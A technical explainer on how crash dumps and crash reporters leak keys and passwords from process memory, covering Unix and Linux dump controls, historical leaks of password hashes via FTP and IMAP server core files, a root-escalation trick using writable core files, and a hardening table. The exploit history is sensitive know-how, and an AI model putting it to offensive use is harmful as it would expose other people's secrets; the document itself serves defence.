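# How core dumps, minidumps and crash reports leak keys and other secrets from process memory

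## What a crash dump holds

A crash dump is a copy of some or all of a computer's memory, saved when a program or operating system fails. Engineers open it in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program's state, to work out what went wrong. Memory also holds the data the program was using at that moment, which may include passwords, decryption keys and the decrypted contents of files. The dump puts this data into an ordinary file, and people who had no access to the running program may well have access to the file.

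The operating system gives each running program, or process, its own range of memory addresses, divided into a few regions. The code region holds the program's instructions. Each thread (a separate line of execution within the process) has its own stack, which holds the local variables of the functions it is running. The heap holds data for which the program requests space as it runs, such as documents, network buffers and most long-lived keys. Mapped files, which include shared libraries, are files on disk that the operating system presents as memory. The processor's registers, which are outside memory, hold the few values that the current instructions are using.

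Most crashes start with an instruction that the processor cannot carry out, such as a read from an address with no memory mapped to it. The processor passes control to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. On Linux, the kernel then sends the process a signal. For certain signals, the default response is to end the process and save a copy of its memory. Debian's *core.5*, the Linux manual page on core files, calls this copy "an image of the process's memory at the time of termination". The kernel writes the image to a file or pipes it to a crash handler, a program that receives dumps. The `gcore` command of the debugger gdb can make the same kind of file without a crash, from a process that is still running.

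Engineers want the memory because an error message covers only the failures that a programmer thought to check for. A crash usually means that some value went wrong earlier, perhaps in a different part of the program, and the message gives only the place where the problem was detected. With a dump, a programmer can look at the values and reason backwards. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) traces the practice to 1951, when the Whirlwind I computer displayed its memory on a screen after a crash and an automatic camera photographed the screen onto microfilm for the next morning. The paper also reports that before releasing Windows Vista, Microsoft's programmers fixed more than 100,000 bugs with tools that analyse code automatically, then used crash reports from test versions to find and fix over 5,000 more. The paper describes Microsoft's own system, so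 it is not a neutral source, but the tools had missed the second group of bugs, which is a good reason not to turn dumps off.

### Four kinds of dump

| Dump | What writes it | Contents by default | Typical size | Where it goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core dump | The Linux or Unix kernel, sometimes through a crash handler | On Linux: registers, stacks, heap and other memory with no file behind it | From a few hundred kilobytes to nearly all the memory the process uses | The process's working directory, or the crash handler's folder |
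| Minidump | The failing program or a crash reporter, through a Windows library function | What a debugger needs to reconstruct the stack of every thread | Small; close to the whole process if set to hold all memory | A file that the calling program chooses, often on its way to the vendor |
| Heap dump | The runtime of a language such as Java, on request or when memory runs out | The program's live objects and the values in them | Close to the size of the heap in use | The runtime's working directory |
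| Kernel crash dump | On Linux, a second kernel; on Windows, the failing system | On Linux, all memory unless a filter removes some; on Windows, whatever the chosen dump type covers | From 64 KB to all physical memory | A local disk or, on Linux, another machine on the network |

By default, a Linux core dump includes anonymous memory, which has no file behind it, and mostly leaves out mapped files, which an engineer can get from the disk anyway. This can expose secrets. If a program maps an encrypted file and decrypts it into a buffer, the dump contains the plaintext but not the ciphertext. The size of the dump depends on how much memory the program is using. In an example in the manual page, the dump of `sleep`, a utility that only waits, is 282,624 bytes, while a server with a large database in memory can produce a file nearly as large as the database.

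A default minidump includes the stacks, where functions often keep a short key as a local variable, but omits most of the heap and with it most long-lived secrets. Options in Microsoft's *MINIDUMP_TYPE enumeration (minidumpapiset.h)* can add global variables, memory pages that values on the stack refer to (which would include a key on the heap if the stack held a pointer to it), or all accessible memory. Another option reduces stack memory to the pointers needed for a stack trace. A further option drops regions that the dump can do without, though Microsoft says this is "not a guarantee that no private information will be present".

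Heap dumps are in one respect the easiest to exploit, because they record each object with its type and field names. A password may sit in a field called "password", whereas in a core dump a reader has to recognise it among raw bytes. Ullrich (2026), in *Java Spring Boot "heapdump" scans*, notes that heap dumps often include the API keys and database passwords that an application uses to connect to other systems. Java's usual runtime, HotSpot, writes a heap dump when memory runs out if the operator has set an option. Oracle's *Command-Line Options* recommends the option for production systems because it has no overhead until the failure happens, and shows a program with a 512 MB heap producing a 507 MB file in about 15 seconds. Another Java runtime, OpenJ9, writes heap and system dumps by default when memory runs out, according to Eclipse OpenJ9's *-XX:[+|-]HeapDumpOnOutOfMemoryError*, so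 an operator may have a dump on disk without having chosen to make one.

When the kernel fails, no program above it can reliably write a file. Linux handles this with kdump. At boot, the kernel reserves a small area of memory and loads a second kernel into it. If the first kernel crashes, the machine switches directly to the second, which leaves the first one's memory intact and presents it as a file, `/proc/vmcore`. The Linux kernel's *Documentation for Kdump* describes how to copy this file to a local disk or another machine with ordinary copy commands. A separate tool, makedumpfile, can filter the image during the copy so that only kernel data remains.

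Windows offers a similar choice. A complete dump may contain data from every process that was running, according to Microsoft's *memory dump file options*. A kernel dump leaves out the memory of user programs, and Microsoft's *Kernel Memory Dump* puts its typical size at about a third of physical memory. It still holds secrets, including disk encryption keys and data on its way to or from the network. Windows can also save a 64 KB "small" dump of a system crash in a folder named Minidump, but from here on "minidump" means the dump of a single application.

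### Why encryption does not keep a secret out

Encryption at rest protects a file on disk, and encryption in transit protects it on the network, but neither protects the data while a program is using it. An ordinary cipher combines the bytes of the key with the bytes of the data, so the processor needs the actual values of both. A program also needs the actual value of a password it presents to a database or a document it shows on screen. A hardware security module, a separate device that decrypts on request and never releases the key, keeps the key out of the process's memory, but the decrypted data still ends up there.

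For example, a small program might open one encrypted file. It first fetches the data encryption key, the symmetric key that decrypts the file. A key server sends this key wrapped, meaning encrypted under a second key, over a secure connection. Before the program decrypts anything, the heap already contains the token the program used to identify itself to the server, the session keys for the connection, the wrapped key and the second key that will unwrap it. A dump at this point would be enough to recover the data encryption key, although no plain copy of it exists yet.

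The program then unwraps the key into a buffer as 32 plain bytes, assuming the common cipher AES with a 256-bit key. A cryptography library expands these into a key schedule of 15 round keys of 16 bytes each, 240 bytes in all. For encryption, the first 32 bytes of the schedule are the original key, so memory now holds two copies of it. The schedule's regular structure also helps anyone searching a dump for keys.

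Passing the key between functions creates more copies, some in places a programmer is unlikely to think of. Patocka (2024) reported in *memcpy is leaking secret data through ZMM vector registers* that memcpy, the standard C function for copying memory, leaves secrets in the processor's vector registers, which are wide registers that move many bytes at a time. Patocka found that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, overwrites its memory before freeing it but does not clear these registers. A core dump includes register contents, so it saves any secret bytes that later instructions have not overwritten.

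After the program reads the file, it frees the key's buffer, which only marks the space as available for reuse. The memory allocator may overwrite a few bytes of the key with its own bookkeeping data, but the rest stays in memory until other data happens to overwrite it. The same is true of the file's decrypted contents, which are in separate buffers.

*Shredding Your Garbage* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2005) describes the resulting gap with two terms. The ideal lifetime of a piece of data runs from the first write to the last read. The natural lifetime runs from the first write until a later use of the same memory overwrites the data. Between the last read and the overwrite, the data remains exposed even though the program no longer needs it. In earlier work, the same group tracked a password from a web form through a whole system and found copies in kernel and window-manager buffers,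 plus dozens in the heap.

Chow and colleagues measured how long released memory keeps its old contents. They filled memory on three everyday machines with recognisable 20-byte stamps, released it, and scanned all physical memory once a day. Between 2 and 4 MB of stamps remained immediately after release, and between 23 KB and 3 MB remained after 14 days. The 23 KB was on a Linux server, which still had about 7 KB after 28 days, mostly in unused gaps between the small blocks into which the kernel divides its own memory.

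These systems date from 2005. The scan covered the whole machine, so the numbers apply more to kernel crash dumps than to core dumps, which leave out memory that the process has already returned to the system. The gaps are still a concern for anyone who relies on filtering, because they belong to the kernel, and a filter that keeps only kernel data would keep them too.

A program can overwrite a key with zeros as soon as it has finished using it, but the compiler may delete that step as useless if the program never reads the buffer again. The GNU C Library has functions that prevent this, but *Erasing Sensitive Data*, in the library's manual on Sourceware, warns that copies may survive in registers and in scratch space on the stack, where no library function can reach them. If the key was only ever in registers, calling an erasing function can even cause the compiler to copy it briefly into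 memory to be erased, while leaving the register copy intact. The manual still recommends erasing in most situations, which seems right because it leaves fewer copies to find.

Erasure also has to happen before the crash. The secure-coding guidance from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University describes a program that allocates a buffer for a secret, uses it, and clears it correctly at the end. If the program crashes before it clears the buffer, the secret may go into the core dump. Careful erasure shortens the period in which a crash can expose the key, but the key is still in memory while the program uses it, and bugs in the code that handles the key or the decrypted data tend to cause crashes during that time.

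### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud programs often run in a virtual machine (the guest), a simulated computer that runs under a hypervisor on a physical machine (the host). The host's operator can normally read the guest's memory. A confidential virtual machine is a guest whose memory the processor protects from the hypervisor and the operator, usually by encrypting it. Programs and the kernel inside the guest still read their memory in plain form.

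An outsider checks such a machine through attestation. The processor signs a report that contains certain settings, such as whether a hardware debug mode is on, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that the guest started with. The outsider verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

A key server sends the data encryption key to the guest only if the attestation report matches the server's policy. The key is then in the guest's memory and follows the path described above. A host that copies the guest's protected memory should get nothing readable, but a dump written by the guest's own kernel is in plaintext. If that file goes to an unencrypted disk or across the network, the processor's protection no longer applies to it.

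### Where a dump can leak

A secret in a dump can escape at four points, and a safeguard at one of them may do nothing at the next.

1. Writing. The kernel, the runtime or a crash handler has to read the process's memory and decide who may have the result. On Linux a crash handler that receives dumps through a pipe runs as root, the all-powerful user, so a mistake in it can give one user the memory of another user's program.

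2. Storage. The file stays on a disk until someone deletes it. Both the traditional core file and the Java heap dump go by default to the working directory of the program that failed, whose permissions nobody may have chosen with secrets in mind, and backups can make further copies.

3. Sending. Many dumps are meant to travel. Microsoft's *minidump files* counts it as an advantage that these files are small enough to send easily over the internet to technical support. The network path matters here, and so does the identity of the recipient, often a crash reporting service that collects files from many machines.

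4. Opening. Engineers read dumps in a debugging environment, which usually has more users and looser controls than the production system that the memory came from. Stripping out the secrets beforehand is difficult, because raw memory carries no labels. Glerum and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's error-reporting system could not locate and filter personal data in stack or heap memory. Microsoft instead collected as little heap data as it could and set rules on what its staff might use the rest for.

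## Unix core files and the switches that limit them (1970s to 2012)

Unix has written core files since at least 1971. The first edition of its manual, in the chapter on file formats that opens with *A.OUT (V)* (1971), lists three causes: an unexpected fault such as an illegal instruction, a quit signal from the user, and a fault in simulated floating-point arithmetic. Unix wrote the file to the program's working directory and named it "core", then an ordinary word for main memory. The file was always 8,256 bytes long, with 8,192 bytes of the program's memory and 64 bytes of system data about the process.

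This was convenient for programmers, who would find the file in the directory where the program had failed. It was also safe enough as long as the program had only the rights of the person running it, since that person could have read the same data anyway.

### Set-user-ID programs

Some programs need more rights than their users have. The `passwd` command, for example, lets people change their own password by editing a file that contains every user's entry. On Unix, a program's owner can mark it as set-user-ID, which makes it run with the owner's rights, whoever starts it. Such a process has a real user ID (the person who started it) and an effective user ID (the account whose rights it has, often root).

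A core dump from a set-user-ID program may contain data that the user has no right to read. Creating the file is also a risk, because the kernel writes it with the program's privileges, in a directory the user picked and at a time the user can choose by sending a signal.

The Unix programmers knew this and wrote in a comment in the sixth edition's signal-handling code, *Unix V6 /usr/sys/ken/sig.c*, that anyone "looking for protection glitches" would probably find many in the core-writing function when a set-user-ID command fails. The function writes memory to the file only if the real and effective user IDs match. But if no core file exists, it creates one before making that check and gives everyone permission to write to it.

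Truscott and Ellis (1981), in *On the Correctness of Set-User-ID programs*, described how to use a file like that to take control of the whole machine without needing any secret from memory. On Seventh Edition Unix, a user could make `passwd` dump core in the directory where the system queued scheduled jobs. The core file belonged to root, but anyone could change it. The user could fill it with commands and rename it as a job, and the system would run it as root.

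Core files also let users get a readable copy of a program they were allowed to run but not read, by making it crash. Gwyn (1983) complained about this in *core dumps on 4.?BSD*. Linux now refuses to dump such programs to prevent this, according to Debian's manual page.

### Password hashes in the core files of FTP and mail servers

The best-documented leaks of the 1990s came from network servers. An FTP server, which transfers files, starts as root so it can check logins against `/etc/shadow`. This file holds a hash, or scrambled form, of each user's password, and an attacker can test guesses against it. After a user logs in, the server switches to running as that user, but parts of the shadow file may still be in its memory.

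In *Solaris (and others) ftpd core dump bug* (1996), Martin Rex reported on October 15 that anyone with an ordinary account on Solaris 2.5, Sun's version of Unix, could crash the FTP server and find root's password hash in a core file that every user could read. A day later, Braathen wrote in *Re: ftpd bug?* (1996) that the core file revealed the entire shadow file on Solaris 2.4 and 2.5. But another participant, James Poland, had found only the user's own password, in plain text, on Solaris 2.5.1.

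The first fixes addressed individual crashes and proved incomplete. Rex noticed that Sun's server no longer crashed in the way people had reported earlier, and inferred that Sun had added the one check they had proposed, which missed the new case. Vadim Kolontsov described two crashing bugs in the FTP server of BSD, the Berkeley version of Unix, and in wu-ftpd, a popular server derived from it. INCIBE's *CVE-1999-0075* (1996), the official record of one of the bugs, rates it medium severity. The following April, Kolontsov (1997), in *WU-FTPD core dump vulnerability (the old patch doesn't work)*, reported that the patch for the other bug was incomplete, and that the latest test version of wu-ftpd still crashed about three months after its maintainer had been warned.

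mudge (1997), in *L0pht Advisory*, showed that the University of Washington's IMAP server had the same problem. The server deliberately aborted on certain internal errors and left a core file containing the shadow passwords in the user's own mail directory. The user could then download the file through the mail server from anywhere on the network.

Marc Slemko pointed out that the attack worked only on systems that let a process dump core after it had changed its user ID, which FreeBSD disallowed for that reason. Dik (1997), in *Re: L0pht Advisory*, quoted Slemko and added that Sun had made the same change in Solaris 2.6. The change cannot have covered everything, because warning3 (2001), in *Solaris 2.6*, still recovered parts of the shadow file from that version's FTP server. Still, a kernel rule was much better than repairing servers, since nobody can find every way to crash one. The rule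 was also overdue, since Sitaker (1997), in *Re: L0pht Advisory*, quoted the "protection glitches" comment from a book with a 1976 copyright and noted that the hole had been public for at least 21 years.

### What Linux does when a process crashes

Linux has such a rule, along with several other switches that can stop or narrow a dump. The order in which the kernel applies them explains most of their gaps. The code around Kees Cook's kernel patch *fs: make dumpable=2 require fully qualified path* (2012) shows much of this order.

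1. The process receives a signal whose default action is to dump core, and it has no handler of its own for that signal.

2. The kernel reads the dumpable flag, a mark on each process that controls whether it may be dumped. If the flag is 0, the kernel writes nothing.

3. The kernel waits for the other threads of the process to stop, so that memory does not change during the copy.

4. The kernel looks up the destination in a setting called `core_pattern`. If this is a file, the kernel compares the size limit with the smallest dump it could write, and gives up if the limit is lower. Otherwise it opens a file that only the owner can read. If the destination is a crash handler, the kernel starts the handler as root and does not enforce the limit.

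5. The kernel goes through the regions of memory, skips those that a filter or the program itself has excluded, and sends the rest to the file or the handler.

### The dumpable flag and suid_dumpable

The flag is normally 1, which allows a dump. According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)*, the kernel resets it to the value of a machine-wide setting, `suid_dumpable`, when a process changes its effective user or group ID, or the IDs it uses to access files. The same happens when a process gains rights by starting a set-user-ID or set-group-ID program, or one with file capabilities (separate pieces of root's power). `suid_dumpable` is 0 by default, which prevents a dump. An FTP server that starts as root and then switches to a user's identity therefore leaves no core file on a Linux machine with default settings.

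Since Linux 2.3.20, a development version from 1999, a program has also been able to set the flag itself with the `PR_SET_DUMPABLE` option of the `prctl` system call. Setting it to 0 prevents both core files and piped dumps, because the kernel checks the flag before it chooses where to send the dump. A value of 0 also prevents the user's other processes from attaching a debugger, so `gcore` fails unless root runs it.

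The kernel sets the flag back to 1 whenever a process starts an ordinary program, according to documentation by Kerrisk, then the maintainer of the Linux manual pages. A startup script therefore cannot turn off dumps with this call for the service it launches. The service has to make the call itself, and a crash before then produces a normal dump. A later change of user ID can also undo the call. If a server sets its flag to 0 and then switches from root to another user on a machine where `suid_dumpable` is 2, the flag becomes 2 and dumps are possible again.

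Alan Cox added `suid_dumpable` in 2005, in Linux 2.6.13, for administrators who needed dumps from privileged programs. His *setuid core dump* defined three modes. Mode 0 keeps the traditional refusal to dump such programs. Mode 1 dumps everything and gives the file to the current user, which lets ordinary users read the memory of privileged programs; Ubuntu's *Dangerous sysctls* recommends never using it. Mode 2, "suidsafe", makes a dump that only root can read.

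Mode 2 protected the core file's contents but again let users place a root-owned file in a directory of their choosing, the problem Truscott and Ellis had described. At first any program could set its own flag to 2, but the kernel developers removed that option after Linux 2.6.17 for security reasons. In June 2012 Cook showed that a version of the attack still worked on machines in mode 2 that wrote core files to the working directory. An ordinary user started `ping`, a privileged program, from the top directory of the file system with a chosen string in its environment, and then crashed it. The kernel left a root-owned, 458,752-byte file there containing the string, although the user had no permission to create files in that directory. Programs that read every file in a configuration directory and skip lines they cannot parse might act on a string planted this way.

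An earlier version of Cook's patch removed mode 2. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel developer, asked for something less disruptive, and since Linux 3.6, mode 2 has worked only if dumps go to a handler or to a full path that the administrator has set. Cook expected few complaints because most users of mode 2, such as Chrome OS, already had a handler.

### The size limit

`RLIMIT_CORE` sets the maximum size of the core file that a process may leave, and a limit of 0 means no file. It came from Berkeley's Unix in the early 1980s. The *Secure Programming Cookbook for C and C++* (O'Reilly) says it was originally used to keep the core files of large programs from filling the disk.

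An administrator can set the limit in a shell with `ulimit -c 0`, and programs started from that shell inherit it. SEI's secure-coding guidance recommends that the program set the limit itself, before it allocates memory for a secret. SEI's sample code sets both the soft limit, which the kernel applies, and the hard limit, which is the highest soft limit an ordinary process can set. The O'Reilly book also describes setting the limit in the program as the better method, because nobody can then run the program with dumps on by mistake.

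All of this advice has a large gap on modern Linux because, according to Debian's manual page, the kernel does not enforce `RLIMIT_CORE` when it pipes dumps to a handler. Linux 2.6.19 introduced piping in 2006, so a machine that had relied on a limit of 0 could lose the protection when someone installed a handler, even if the service itself had not changed. Since Linux 2.6.24, the kernel has been able to pass the limit to the handler as an argument, `%c`, which the usual command line for systemd-coredump includes. The limit then has an effect only if the handler applies it.

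People who give advice on core file limits often overlook handlers that ignore the limit. In *Does Vault leak secrets in core dumps?*, Surana (2017) asked how to keep keys out of dumps from Vault, HashiCorp's server for storing secrets. One person replied that a limit of 0 "will guarantee" that no core file appears. That is true only if the kernel writes the file itself or the handler respects the limit. The limit also doesn't stop `gcore`, which can dump a process that hasn't crashed.

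### core_pattern and containers

The setting `/proc/sys/kernel/core_pattern`, which appeared in Linux 2.4.21 and 2.6, started as a way to name core files. An administrator can set it to a full path so that all dumps go to one protected directory instead of each program's working directory. If the setting begins with a pipe symbol (`|`), the rest is the command line of a program that handles the dump. Systems that use systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions, often send dumps to systemd-coredump, which usually saves compressed files in `/var/lib/systemd/coredump/`.

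To discard every dump, an administrator can set the pattern to `|/bin/false`, a program that exits immediately without reading anything. Ubuntu gives the commands for this. Leaving the pattern empty is less reliable because it disables dumps only if `core_uses_pid` is 0. If that setting is 1, the kernel writes files whose names start with a dot, which ordinary directory listings do not show. The `core_pipe_limit` setting caps the number of dumps that handlers can receive at once, but 0 means no cap.

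`core_pattern` applies to the whole machine, including its containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, users and process numbers, but it shares the host's kernel and so uses the host's setting for where core dumps go. If the host writes core files, the kernel looks up the path inside the container's own file system. If the host uses a handler, the kernel runs it as root outside the container and gives it the memory of the crashed process.

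A company that runs its software in containers on someone else's machine may therefore be sending its dumps to the machine's owner without having chosen to. Setting the size limit to 0 inside the container may not prevent this, for the reason given above. The dumpable flag still works because it belongs to the process. The two methods described below for leaving memory out of a dump also still work.

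Ubuntu advises administrators not to install a handler they do not trust. It recommends Apport or systemd-coredump, though both have had flaws that exposed dumps to the wrong users.

### Leaving out part of the memory

Since Linux 2.6.23, released in 2007, each process has had a `coredump_filter` file under `/proc`. Each bit in the file's value controls whether one kind of memory goes into the process's dump.

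| Bit | Memory | Included by default | Linux version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Private anonymous memory, such as the heap and stacks | Yes | 2.6.23 |
| 1 | Shared anonymous memory | Yes | 2.6.23 |
| 2 | Private file mappings | No | 2.6.23 |
| 3 | Shared file mappings | No | 2.6.23 |
| 4 | ELF headers, which describe the program and library files in memory | Yes, if the kernel's builder chose this | 2.6.24 |
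| 5 | Private huge pages (large units of memory, used for speed) | Yes | 2.6.28 |
| 6 | Shared huge pages | No | 2.6.28 |
| 7 | Private DAX pages (files on memory-like storage, read in place) | No | 4.4 |
| 8 | Shared DAX pages | No | 4.4 |

Bits 0, 1, 4 and 5 have the values 1, 2, 16 and 32. They add up to 51, or 33 in hexadecimal, so the default appears as 0x33.

The filter is useful when a program keeps its sensitive data in one kind of memory and the evidence of a crash in another. For example, a database might hold decrypted records in shared anonymous memory. Setting the filter to 0x31 clears bit 1, which leaves those records out of the dump but keeps the stacks. Child processes inherit the filter and keep it when they execute a new program, so a startup script can set it for a service.

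The filter does much less to protect keys, because bit 0 covers both the heap, where a key may be stored, and the stack, which an engineer needs to read. Bit 0 also covers any decrypted file or set of model weights that a program has copied into ordinary memory. A value of 0x10 leaves out all of this memory and keeps the ELF headers and the registers. An engineer could then see which instruction failed but not the chain of function calls that led to it. Even this small dump may contain secrets, because Patocka found that copied secrets can stay in vector registers.

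Since Linux 3.4, released in 2012, a program can call `madvise` with the flag `MADV_DONTDUMP` to exclude a range of addresses from any core dump. The dump still contains the stacks and the rest of the heap, so it remains useful to engineers.

The programmer still has to know where the secret is. The flag works on whole pages, usually 4 KB each, so the key needs pages of its own. The flag does not cover copies that a library made elsewhere, such as an expanded key schedule or a network buffer, or data already decrypted with the key. The language and the kernel also have to support it. Surana asked why Vault did not use the flag when libsodium, a cryptography library, did. Michael Fischer replied that HashiCorp wrote Vault in Go, whose standard system-call package did not yet include the flag, and that some distributions still under support ran kernels older than 3.4.

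### Hardening one service

In this example, a service fetches a data encryption key at startup and uses it to decrypt files for other programs. It runs under its own user account on a machine where systemd-coredump handles dumps. With default settings, a crash would write the key to a compressed file, and Oracle's description of the handler's access check implies that the service's own account could read that file. The administrator and the programmer could add the following lines.

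| Line | Where it goes | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| `LimitCORE=0` | The service's systemd unit file | A core file written by the kernel | A piped dump, unless the handler respects the limit; `gcore` |
| `prctl(PR_SET_DUMPABLE, 0)` | The program, after its last change of user ID and before it fetches the key | Core files, piped dumps, and debuggers run from the same account | A dump from a crash before this line; a debugger run by root |
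| `madvise(buf, len, MADV_DONTDUMP)` | The program, before it puts the key in the buffer | The buffer appearing in a dump if someone turns dumps back on | Other copies of the key; decrypted files; registers |
| `Storage=none` | `/etc/systemd/coredump.conf` | systemd-coredump keeping a copy of any program's memory | The kernel passing memory to the handler; a log entry, possibly with a list of function calls |
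| `ProcessSizeMax=0` | The same file | The handler analysing the dump to produce that list | A short log entry about the crash |
| `fs.suid_dumpable=0` | A file in `/etc/sysctl.d/` | Dumps from set-user-ID programs and others that have changed identity | Dumps from ordinary programs, including this service |

The `prctl` call provides most of the protection. The other lines matter if it fails or if a later version of the program leaves it out. The kernel ignores `LimitCORE=0` for piped dumps, but the setting is still useful because a handler may apply the limit itself, and the kernel will enforce it if someone replaces the handler with a plain file.

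The last three lines affect every program on the machine. If other services there need dumps, the administrator can leave `Storage` at its default, `external`, which saves dumps as files on disk, and rely on the first three lines to protect this service. The remaining option, `journal`, stores dumps in the system log, which is risky if the log is sent to other machines. On a machine where nothing needs dumps, setting `core_pattern` to `|/bin/false` is simpler than using the two systemd-coredump lines and also keeps the memory from reaching that handler.

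*Core Dumps*, from the security-focused Linux distribution Kicksecure, advises administrators to test their configuration. They could give a copy of a service a dummy key, crash it with a signal, and run `coredumpctl list` to see whether systemd-coredump recorded a dump. The configuration does not affect kdump.

### The argument over turning dumps off

In the 1997 advisory, mudge argued for disabling core dumps in production. Very few people know what to do with a core file except delete it, mudge wrote, and those who do can reproduce the crash in a controlled environment.

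SEI likewise recommends disabling dumps in programs that handle secrets. It rates the severity of a leak to disk as medium, the likelihood as "unlikely" and the cost of fixing the problem as high, which puts the recommendation at the lowest of its three priority levels. These ratings also cover memory that the system swaps out to disk. Kicksecure goes further and turns dumps off for the whole system. Users who need them can install an extra package, but Kicksecure recommends it only for specific machines because it describes security and debugging as "conflicting optimization goals".

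HashiCorp's position on Vault was less clear. Matthew Irish of HashiCorp told Surana that core dumps were outside Vault's threat model, the set of attacks it aims to resist, because the model excluded anyone able to inspect the memory of a running Vault. Jeff Mitchell added that Go programs do not dump core by default. Irish's argument is reasonable for an attacker who already controls the machine but weaker for a core dump, because the file can outlast the process and reach people who never had access to the running server.

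Joseph Sible objected in a comment on SEI's page that disabling dumps altogether is "using a bazooka to kill a fly". He said it makes crashes much harder to debug for no good reason, and that programmers should exclude only the sensitive data. The O'Reilly book also says that disabling dumps makes debugging harder, and suggests the compromise of allowing them only in debug builds.

That compromise, like mudge's answer, assumes that engineers can reproduce a fault when they want to. They often can, but some faults depend on unusual input, heavy load or the exact timing of several threads, and may occur only once in several months on a production machine. The thousands of bugs that Microsoft found through crash reports from Windows Vista suggest that such faults make up more than a small share of the total. The production dump may be the only evidence of such a fault.

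Sible's alternative has a weakness too, because it depends on the programmer knowing where the secrets are. That is realistic for one long-lived key in its own buffer, but much less so for a server full of session tokens, customers' documents and library code that makes its own copies.

Whether to disable core dumps probably depends on the program. Disabling them makes sense for a small service that does little except hold a key, because it has little code that could contain a rare bug and a leaked dump could be very damaging. The choice is harder for a large application with a long history of obscure crashes. Its developers could move the long-lived keys into a small separate process with dumps disabled, and keep dumps for the rest. The application's dumps would still contain whatever it had decrypted, and would need the same protection as that data.

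## Crash reporters that send memory over the network (1990s to 2013)

A dump is most useful to the people who wrote the program, and for commercial software they usually work for another company. In the 1990s, Windows came with a tool called Dr. Watson that recorded crashes on the user's machine, and users decided whether to send the record to anyone. According to Glerum and colleagues, some earlier systems had sent core dumps to the computer's manufacturer over telecommunication networks.

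Two groups at Microsoft were working on automatic reporting in the late 1990s. The Windows group had a tool that could diagnose a system crash from its dump, and planned a website where administrators would upload dumps by hand. The Office group had a tool that collected a stack trace and a small part of the heap after a crash and uploaded them to Microsoft. Microsoft combined the two into Windows Error Reporting (WER), which went into use in 1999 and received its first million reports within eight months. The Awl's *The Errors of Our Ways* dates WER to 2001, when Windows XP included it. By 2009 about a billion computers ran WER.

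Other developers built similar systems. Netscape's browser had one called Talkback, and Google published Breakpad, a free library that any application could include. Mozilla adopted Breakpad for Firefox and wrote a server, Socorro, to receive the reports. Google later developed Crashpad to succeed Breakpad. Companies such as Sentry and BugSplat now receive reports for developers who do not want to run their own server.

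### The minidump format

Breakpad and Crashpad use the minidump format on Windows and other operating systems. A minidump file starts with a 32-byte header. According to Microsoft's *MINIDUMP_HEADER structure (minidumpapiset.h)*, the header gives the format version, the number of data streams and the position of a directory listing them. Each stream holds one kind of data, and Microsoft's *MINIDUMP_STREAM_TYPE enumeration (minidumpapiset.h)* defines more than twenty kinds.

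A debugger needs only a few of a minidump's streams to reconstruct a crash. The exception stream identifies the thread that failed and the reason. The thread list gives the registers and the location of each stack, and a memory stream holds the stacks' bytes. The debugger uses the module list to match each code address to its program or library file.

The program that writes the dump chooses how much memory to include, using the options in the table below. It can combine options by adding their values. For example, 0x1 and 0x40 add up to 0x41, which includes the stacks, the global variables and any memory pages that the stacks refer to.

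| Option | Value | Effect | Secrets affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MiniDumpNormal` | 0x0 | Includes what a debugger needs to trace every thread's stack | Keys and tokens in local variables |
| `MiniDumpWithDataSegs` | 0x1 | Adds global variables | Passwords and keys that the program keeps for its whole run |
| `MiniDumpWithFullMemory` | 0x2 | Adds all accessible memory | Everything the process holds |
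| `MiniDumpFilterMemory` | 0x8 | Removes everything from the stacks except the pointers needed for a trace | Removes nearly all secrets on the stacks |
| `MiniDumpWithIndirectlyReferencedMemory` | 0x40 | Adds pages that stack values refer to | Heap buffers in use at the time of the crash |
| `MiniDumpFilterModulePaths` | 0x80 | Removes details such as user names from file paths | No effect on memory contents |
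| `MiniDumpWithPrivateReadWriteMemory` | 0x200 | Adds memory that the program can read and write | Most of the heap |
| `MiniDumpWithAvxXStateContext` | 0x200000 | Adds vector registers | Bytes left behind by copying functions, as Patocka described |

The header has a field for these values, so a company that receives minidumps could check the field on arrival and keep full-memory files out of its general collection. It would have to trust the sending program to fill in the field correctly.

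WER has its own presets, which Microsoft calls micro, mini, heap and triage dumps. Glerum and colleagues report that in 2009 its ordinary minidumps held stacks, selected data sections from each module, 256 bytes of code around each thread's current instruction, and any small areas of heap that the program had registered for inclusion. A developer who registers a block of settings for debugging may forget that it includes a password.

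A minidump that includes only stacks can still expose a key. For example, a function might copy a 32-byte key into a local array and call a second function to sign a message with it. If the second function crashes, the first has not finished, so its local variables are still on the stack and the minidump contains the whole key. An access token can end up in a dump the same way if a function builds a web request in a local buffer.

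A key may also remain on the stack after the function that used it has returned. Later functions reuse the same stretch of stack, and one might reserve a 4,096-byte buffer over the key, then crash after filling the first 500 bytes. The other 3,596 bytes still hold whatever earlier functions left there. `MiniDumpFilterMemory` would remove the key in both cases, but also the values of local variables, which are often what an engineer most wants to see.

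### One upload, step by step

In this example, a desktop application uses Crashpad and sends its crash reports to a hosted service. The details differ between products, but the order of the steps is typical.

1. The application crashes, and the operating system raises an exception. When it started, the application registered with a handler, a separate process that now learns of the crash. So far the memory is readable only by whoever could read it before. With the older Breakpad, the handler is a library inside the application, according to Google's *Breakpad Client Libraries*, and a separate program does the uploading.

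2. The handler reads the crashed process. On Windows, a program that uses Microsoft's standard function for this needs permission to query the process and read its memory, as Microsoft's *MiniDumpWriteDump function (minidumpapiset.h)* explains. Other programs running under the same user account can often get the same permission. Reading from outside is more reliable because the crash may have damaged the application's own memory. Apple's iOS does not allow it, so there Crashpad has to work inside the failing process, and Chromium's *iOS Crashpad Overview Design* notes that it misses some crashes, including those caused by lack of memory.

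3. The handler writes a minidump to a database on the local disk. Anyone who can read that folder can now read the secrets in the file, even after the application has closed. The report also carries an identifier for the installation, described in Chromium's *Crashpad Overview Design*, so the developer can tell which reports came from the same copy of the program.

4. The handler checks whether the user has agreed to uploads. Chromium calls it "critical" that no report leaves without consent. But the minidump already exists by this point, so a user who refuses may still have a copy of the application's memory on disk.

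5. The handler uploads the file to an address that the application supplied when it started the handler, as the Crashpad source code on Rust Digger shows. The recipient is whoever runs that server. If the address begins with "http" instead of "https", anyone on the network path can read the file too.

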